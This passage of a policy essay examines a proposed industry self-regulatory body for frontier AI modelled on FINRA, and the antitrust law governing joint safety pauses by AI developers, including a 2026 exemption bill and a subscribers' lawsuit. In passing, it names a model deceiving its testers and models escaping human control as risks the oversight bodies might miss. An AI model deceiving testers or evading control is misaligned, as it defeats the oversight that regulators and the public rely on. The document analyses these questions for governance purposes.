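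A liability pool gives members a similar reason to care about each other's conduct, though under Ball's plan each developer would pay only for harm involving its own models. The commission would find it hard to carry out its threat to revoke a body's licence. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. If most leading developers belonged to one body, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate. Thomas sees the opposite problem in small bodies, where a developer would have few fellow members to put pressure on it.

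The value of the reward also depends on how much the lawsuits it prevents would have cost the developer. A developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway gains little from protection against claims it could never pay. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. Developers could then still be sued over larger disasters, but fewer developers would accept the offer.

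### Who pays the inspector

The main objection to an AI version of FINRA is that the companies would control it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, compare industry funding to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public directors may not prevent company control, because those directors can come to share the industry's interests. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards.

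Supporters reply that the work is too expensive to do without industry money. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 200 would cost $200 million, nearly 70 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. He would collect the money through a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The levy would make the SRO less dependent on any one developer, but some developers would still be paying it, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the largest suppliers of computing power and also develop AI. Thomas also proposes that the law set upper and lower limits on the levy. These would protect the budget better, because the companies could not cut it to punish a strict ruling.

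Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a body can inspect only what it is allowed to see. Outside testers currently work under confidentiality agreements, and developers decide which models to show them. Hassabis would start with voluntary access and make it compulsory later. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that he understood the practical reasons for starting this way but wanted a precise timetable for the change. Without one, a developer could cooperate while the tests were easy and withdraw when it expected to fail.

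The body would also hold secrets and have early access to every leading model, both of which foreign spies would want. Google proposes staff with security clearances. That would help the body work with intelligence agencies, but would make it harder for the public to judge whether the tests were any good.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace ...*, goes further. Writing for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, he argues from the history of financial regulation that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas would agree that an industry body needs a government supervisor, but he thinks a regulator run entirely by the government would be too slow and have too few experts. Congress could in principle let an agency pay $1 million salaries and skip the usual rulemaking procedures. Thomas says it has never given a direct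 regulator such freedom but has repeatedly given it to SROs. His argument depends on Congress continuing to act this way, which a serious AI accident could change.

The companies' rivalry may help with enforcement. Thomas argues that each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one will usually want the SRO to enforce it. FINRA's record gives some reason for caution, because Nasdaq dealers were competitors too, and for years they all gained from the same wide price gap. AI developers might likewise agree to ignore a rule that slowed all of them down.

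### Two constitutional objections

The Cato Institute accepts that FINRA's approach has appeal but doubts that an AI version would stay fast. An SRO that can keep an AI model off the market needs close government supervision, as Alpine's case shows, and supervision brings approvals, appeals and delay. Cato expects such an SRO to end up resembling an ordinary federal agency, which it thinks has gradually happened in finance.

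Cato would split the work among several specialised bodies. A cybersecurity body could report to the government's cybersecurity agency, and a biology body to the health department. These bodies could test models and write standards, but the government would either make any decision to punish a company or block a release, or review it before it took effect. Routine work could then move quickly, and only the most serious decisions would require a full hearing.

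Thomas had criticised a similar idea in April because competition between bodies can weaken standards, a danger Cato also recognises. A general-purpose model would probably have to satisfy all of the bodies at once, and they could all miss a danger that fitted none of their subjects, such as a model deceiving its testers. Cato would have one technical centre set a minimum standard for all of them. Cato's division between testing and punishment is more persuasive, and Thomas's July design moves partway towards it by leaving major penalties to the supervisor.

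Morgan (2026) rejects the model altogether in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for free enterprise. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, officials who exercise significant executive power must usually be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. FINRA's staff and directors enforce federal law without being appointed under the clause, so Morgan believes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that Congress cannot copy it.

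Proponents answer that a government agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. This deals well with the nondelegation problem but only partly with Morgan's, because the SRO's own staff would still investigate and charge companies. Courts have so far been reluctant to accept such challenges to FINRA, and Alpine's failed. Still, a new body would probably face the same kind of lawsuit in its first years, while it was trying to establish its authority.

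Since the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. One of Thomas's main arguments for an SRO is that the president could not dismiss its directors, which would protect AI safety rules from changes of government. But this independence also strengthens Morgan's objection to officials exercising public power outside the president's control.

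### A dozen members in place of thousands

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without disturbing the market. Thomas estimates that an AI body might have about a dozen members, and each would be politically powerful. He accepts that it would therefore need a stronger board, protection for whistleblowers and a supervisor willing to intervene.

He also sees advantages in inspectors being able to watch a dozen companies far more closely, which would make it harder for a fraudster such as Madoff to hide. Small brokers complain that FINRA's rules favour large firms, but a company that already spends billions of dollars training a model can afford to comply. Both points are reasonable, though close attention helps only if inspectors know what to look for. Madoff was prominent, and the SEC looked at his firm several times without finding the fraud.

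A small membership does more to weaken the threat of expulsion. Each leading developer may be as hard to cut off as the card processor Heartland was, and the government may depend on it too, so an SRO would be unlikely to shut one down. It could more realistically suspend or delay a single model, which could still cost the developer a great deal but would leave its older models available to customers. Thomas and Hassabis both provide for something like this. Google's white paper does not specify what would happen to a developer that failed an audit.

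### Starting without Congress

Only Congress can make membership compulsory, but Thomas suggests the president could start sooner. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president organise industry for national defence, the government could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. The new group would write testing standards and submit them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, for approval. Federal agencies could then limit their purchases to developers that followed the standards.

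Losing federal contracts would hurt developers, but many could survive it, as Anthropic did in 2026 after a dispute over military use. That dispute might also lead developers to doubt that the government would use its buying power only to enforce safety standards.

CAISI would need to be stable and respected to serve as a backstop, and in 2026 it was neither. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Kahn reports that the centre was believed to have lost influence in a struggle between departments over which should lead on AI. Even the SEC, which had staff, legal powers and decades of experience when it supervised FINRA, missed Madoff's fraud.

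## Antitrust law and agreements among AI developers

Unless the government exempted their agreement, AI developers that enforced a common code would have to comply with section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat some agreements as automatically illegal under the per se rule, whatever the companies' reasons. These usually include agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

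The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can all bring antitrust cases. Customers and competitors can sue too, and can collect three times their losses. A developer with one agency's informal approval could therefore still face a suit from someone else.

### Why a binding code resembles a cartel

Suppose six developers promise two months of outside testing before each release. To make the promise binding, they sign a contract, let an auditor into their laboratories, tell one another when a model fails, and fine any member that releases early. Companies that fix prices need much the same arrangements. Each company gains by secretly undercutting the others, so a cartel, like a safety code, lasts only if its members can catch and punish cheating.

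Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a joint pause effective would also prove that the companies had an agreement and show its terms. Price-fixers rarely write their agreements down, which makes cases against them hard to prove, but a safety code would leave the contract, the audit reports and a record of the fines as evidence. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to prefer a vague pledge with no penalty, which may partly explain why the joint pledges since 2023 took that form.

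Many enforced codes are still lawful. The legal risk is greatest when members agree to shut out a competitor or to hold back their own products, and the Supreme Court has treated these as separate problems.

### Shutting out a competitor

In the 1930s, American dress designers were losing sales to manufacturers that copied their designs and sold the copies for less. The designers set up the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to supply shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals to decide which dresses were copies, audited its members' books, and fined members that supplied a blacklisted shop. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency". The Court agreed with the FTC that there was no need to hear evidence that the boycott was reasonable.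 It also held that the designers could not act together to punish copying, even if copying was illegal.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) involved a Texas securities dealer, Harold Silver, who was not a member of the exchange but relied on private telephone lines to firms that were. The exchange told its members to cut the lines. Such a boycott would ordinarily have been illegal per se, but Congress had given exchanges a duty to regulate themselves, so the Court accepted that the exchange might have been able to justify it. The exchange lost because it gave Silver no notice or chance to reply and refused to tell him its reasons.

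Lower courts then had to decide whether every group needed to hold a hearing before expelling a member. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, had expelled one without a hearing. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal. Procedure had mattered in Silver's case because a statute backed the exchange's self-regulation. Without such a statute, holding a fair hearing also does not make a per se illegal boycott legal. Under the ruling, an expulsion from a cooperative is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something that firms need to compete. Otherwise, courts apply the rule of reason.

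A court would probably use the rule of reason if the Frontier Model Forum expelled a developer, because xAI builds and sells frontier models without being a member. But if Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to deny computing power to any developer that skipped safety tests, a developer without its own data centres might be unable to compete, and a court could condemn the boycott without considering its purpose. The legal risk is therefore highest when exclusion would harm the developer most, which is also when the threat of exclusion would be most effective.

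A group can still improve its chances under the rule of reason by writing down its safety standard, applying it equally to all members, and having people who do not compete with the accused firm hear the case. These steps help to show that the group acted for safety and not to remove a rival. They do not prevent a lawsuit. Particle, for example, sued Epic over conduct that Carequality had largely accepted.

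### Holding back products for the sake of safety

The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs that endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so judges could not ask whether a particular industry would be safer without it. The Court added that many ordinary products, such as cars and drugs, can be dangerous, and that exempting them all would practically repeal the act.

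AI developers that agreed to slow down would make a similar argument. But a rule that delays a model until it passes a test for dangerous abilities deals with the danger itself, whereas the engineers restricted bidding, which affects safety only indirectly. This is a better distinction than the one Felstead draws. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from the companies. The point about buyers applies to the engineers too, since people who drive over a badly designed bridge have usually bought nothing from the engineer.

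The developers might never get to make this argument, because a joint pause limits output and courts ordinarily treat such limits as illegal per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court made an exception for college football and applied the rule of reason, because a sport cannot exist unless the teams agree on rules, though the college association still lost. This exception does not fit AI developers well, because they can sell models without any agreement among themselves. They would do better to argue that judges have no experience with safety pauses, since courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements.

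### A scheme for pausing together

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for a joint pause:

1. Testers examine each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop their own work on similar models.
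4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they meet set safety thresholds.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four versions of the scheme and shows that the legal risk depends on what obliges the other developers to stop at the third step. If only public pressure pushes them to stop, the risk is small because they have not agreed to anything. But public pressure has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

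A contract among the developers would be much riskier, since it would commit them to limit what they develop and sell, and a court could find it illegal per se. They could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, who would tell all of them to stop if any developer's model failed. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests. However, one company's failure would still halt the others' work. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted terms from the same cinema chain, knowing that the others had received the same proposal. A court could infer a similar conspiracy from developers' separate contracts with a shared auditor.

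In the final version, a law requires the pause. Companies that obey the law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem disappears.

OpenAI's charter shows how a promise by one company can turn into an agreement. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. The charter mentions "case-by-case agreements", and carrying them out could amount to an illegal restriction on output.

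### From threat reports to a binding pause

Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably survive a challenge. The table below combines his analysis with the Supreme Court's boycott cases, starting with the safest activity.

| Activity | Main legal danger | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of threats, incidents and safety methods | Companies also reveal prices or release dates | Low |
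| Testing one another's released models | Few, if the tests stay on safety | Low |
| Testing one another's unreleased models | Testers learn a rival's commercial plans | Low to moderate |
| Writing a common safety standard | Members design it to burden a competitor | Low to moderate |
| Expelling a member that breaks the standard | A court treats the expulsion as a boycott | Moderate; high if the group controls something firms need |
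| Pausing when a shared auditor says so | One company's failure stops another's output | High |
| Signing a contract to pause together | A court finds an illegal limit on output | Highest |

An agreement can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. If two developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to fund more research, a court would probably treat the agreement as ordinary price fixing. It would probably be just as strict if they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work.

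### The push for an exemption in 2026

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would presume lawful, such as those whose members had no more than 20 per cent of the market. The leading AI developers would probably not have qualified, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would judge other cases. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

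In February 2026, with Ferguson now chairing the FTC, the agencies opened a public inquiry into possible new guidelines. Several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work by AI laboratories. In November, antitrust experts were still calling for guidance.

Meanwhile, Congress began working on an antitrust exemption. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed one in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have protected companies that shared information to coordinate a delay, unless the attorney general or the FTC decided they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

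On 23 July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a stronger version. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious AI risks and also agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI. The risks include models that help people make biological weapons and models that escape human control. Before starting a delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written description of the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk. The attorney general could still seek a court order against an agreement likely to make AI more dangerous overall.

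The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against foreign companies that copy American models. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google among the bill's supporters and names the Frontier Model Forum as a body through which companies could coordinate. The Senate had held no roll-call vote on the bill by late August, according to PolicyRisk, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage.

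The subject attracted much more attention on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on developers to slow down together. He asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported his proposals the same day. Altman also said OpenAI did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

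Officials and lawmakers were hostile. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt by leading companies to protect themselves from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond Amodei's waiver for conversations, since companies can discuss how a slowdown might work without agreeing to one. By mid-November the companies had obtained neither the exemption nor the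 waiver.

### What the subscribers' lawsuit alleges

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

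Their main evidence is Amodei's essay and the replies of the other three executives, all of which are public. They argue that coordination began months earlier. In a signed statement in July, senior employees of several laboratories had described the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

The executives' public statements do not establish that their companies agreed to anything. Someone can support a proposal without promising to carry it out, and Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he thought some of the necessary discussions had not yet happened. The July statement is even weaker evidence, because antitrust law generally allows competitors to petition the government together. The accord that all four companies signed 11 days after the lawsuit does not limit how fast they may develop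 AI.

However, competitors can also make an illegal agreement in public. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption may help the plaintiffs, although he did not say that the work he had in mind included a slowdown. To win, the plaintiffs would need to show that the companies reached an understanding that harmed subscribers. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), they must allege facts that suggest a real agreement even to survive a motion to dismiss. Evidence that the companies changed their release plans after 12 September would help the plaintiffs much more than the essay does. Coverage so far describes the filing but no ruling.

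The suit may influence the companies regardless of its merits. If a public exchange about slowing down can lead to a class action, a company's general counsel has a strong reason to keep executives from negotiating the details.

### Five ways to make cooperation safer

The agencies could act fastest by issuing new guidelines stating that they would judge joint safety tests, and perhaps some pauses, under the rule of reason. But guidelines would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, and a later administration could withdraw them.

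Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. A letter would suit a plan with definite terms, such as a contract with a shared auditor. Like guidelines, it would not prevent a customer from suing. Just Security adds that such reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent danger.

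Congress could also amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which already guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying research ventures. Ventures that notify the government can also limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict the sale or supply of products. Felstead suggests that Congress permit pauses tied to a specific danger, provided that the process is transparent, reviewable and limited in time. Companies would still have to defend the pause as reasonable in court, so the *Professional Engineers* case would remain a problem unless Congress told judges to consider safety.

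The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection without new legislation. The president must first find a threat to national defence. The government then sponsors the agreement and supervises the companies' meetings. The attorney general must also confirm that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that stay within the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it to slow AI development would require a government that wanted a slowdown, and President Trump has rejected calls to limit AI.

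Finally, Congress could pass a new law. The Banks and Schiff bill is partly modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. According to ArcaMax, political objections were holding up a long-term renewal of even that law in June 2026. Congress could instead require developers to pause when a model crosses a set threshold, or give immunity to a supervised industry body.

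The bill would protect a promise to delay more clearly than the means of enforcing it. Its text does not mention penalties for a company that breaks the agreement. Members could argue that the exemption covers a fine because it was part of the agreement they reported to the Justice Department. But if they cut the offender off from computing power, a court might decide that the exemption does not cover the boycott. Companies would need to know which penalties are exempt before they relied on the bill for a binding pause.

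### Does the law need to change?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Almost all opposed a special antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance or business review letters. One thought a standard-setting body could deal with safety under existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, similarly says that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

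They are probably right about sharing threat reports and testing models, but a binding pause is much harder to defend. Another of the Chamber's experts pointed out that *Professional Engineers* may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If so, guidelines that approved a pause because it made AI safer would rely on reasoning that courts could reject.

Supporters of an exemption also argue that legal uncertainty deters companies from lawful cooperation. A company that expects to win in court may still want to avoid years of litigation and the risk of triple damages. This uncertainty has reportedly kept the Frontier Model Forum's members from discussing how to counter the copying of their models, even though they have a commercial interest in stopping it. They have less to gain from joint safety work, so a similar legal risk could deter them more.

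Others see the beginnings of a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Companies have used safety rules against competitors before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited new members to a fire-safety association to vote down a proposal to add plastic conduit to its electrical code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to the steel conduit makers.

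The "moat-digging" charge is more convincing against a costly safety standard than against a pause. A standard that only the largest developers can afford would keep small ones out, while a pause by the leaders would give everyone else time to catch up. But a pause could also raise the leaders' profits, as an ordinary cartel would, if they all spent less on training new models and their subscribers kept paying.

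The conditions attached to an exemption therefore matter. Felstead favours a narrow exemption but opposes a general one, and would require a pause to be temporary and open to review. The Senate bill sets no time limit and would keep the companies' notices to the Justice Department secret. Customers and smaller competitors might not know about a delay, so they would have little chance to challenge one that lasted too long.
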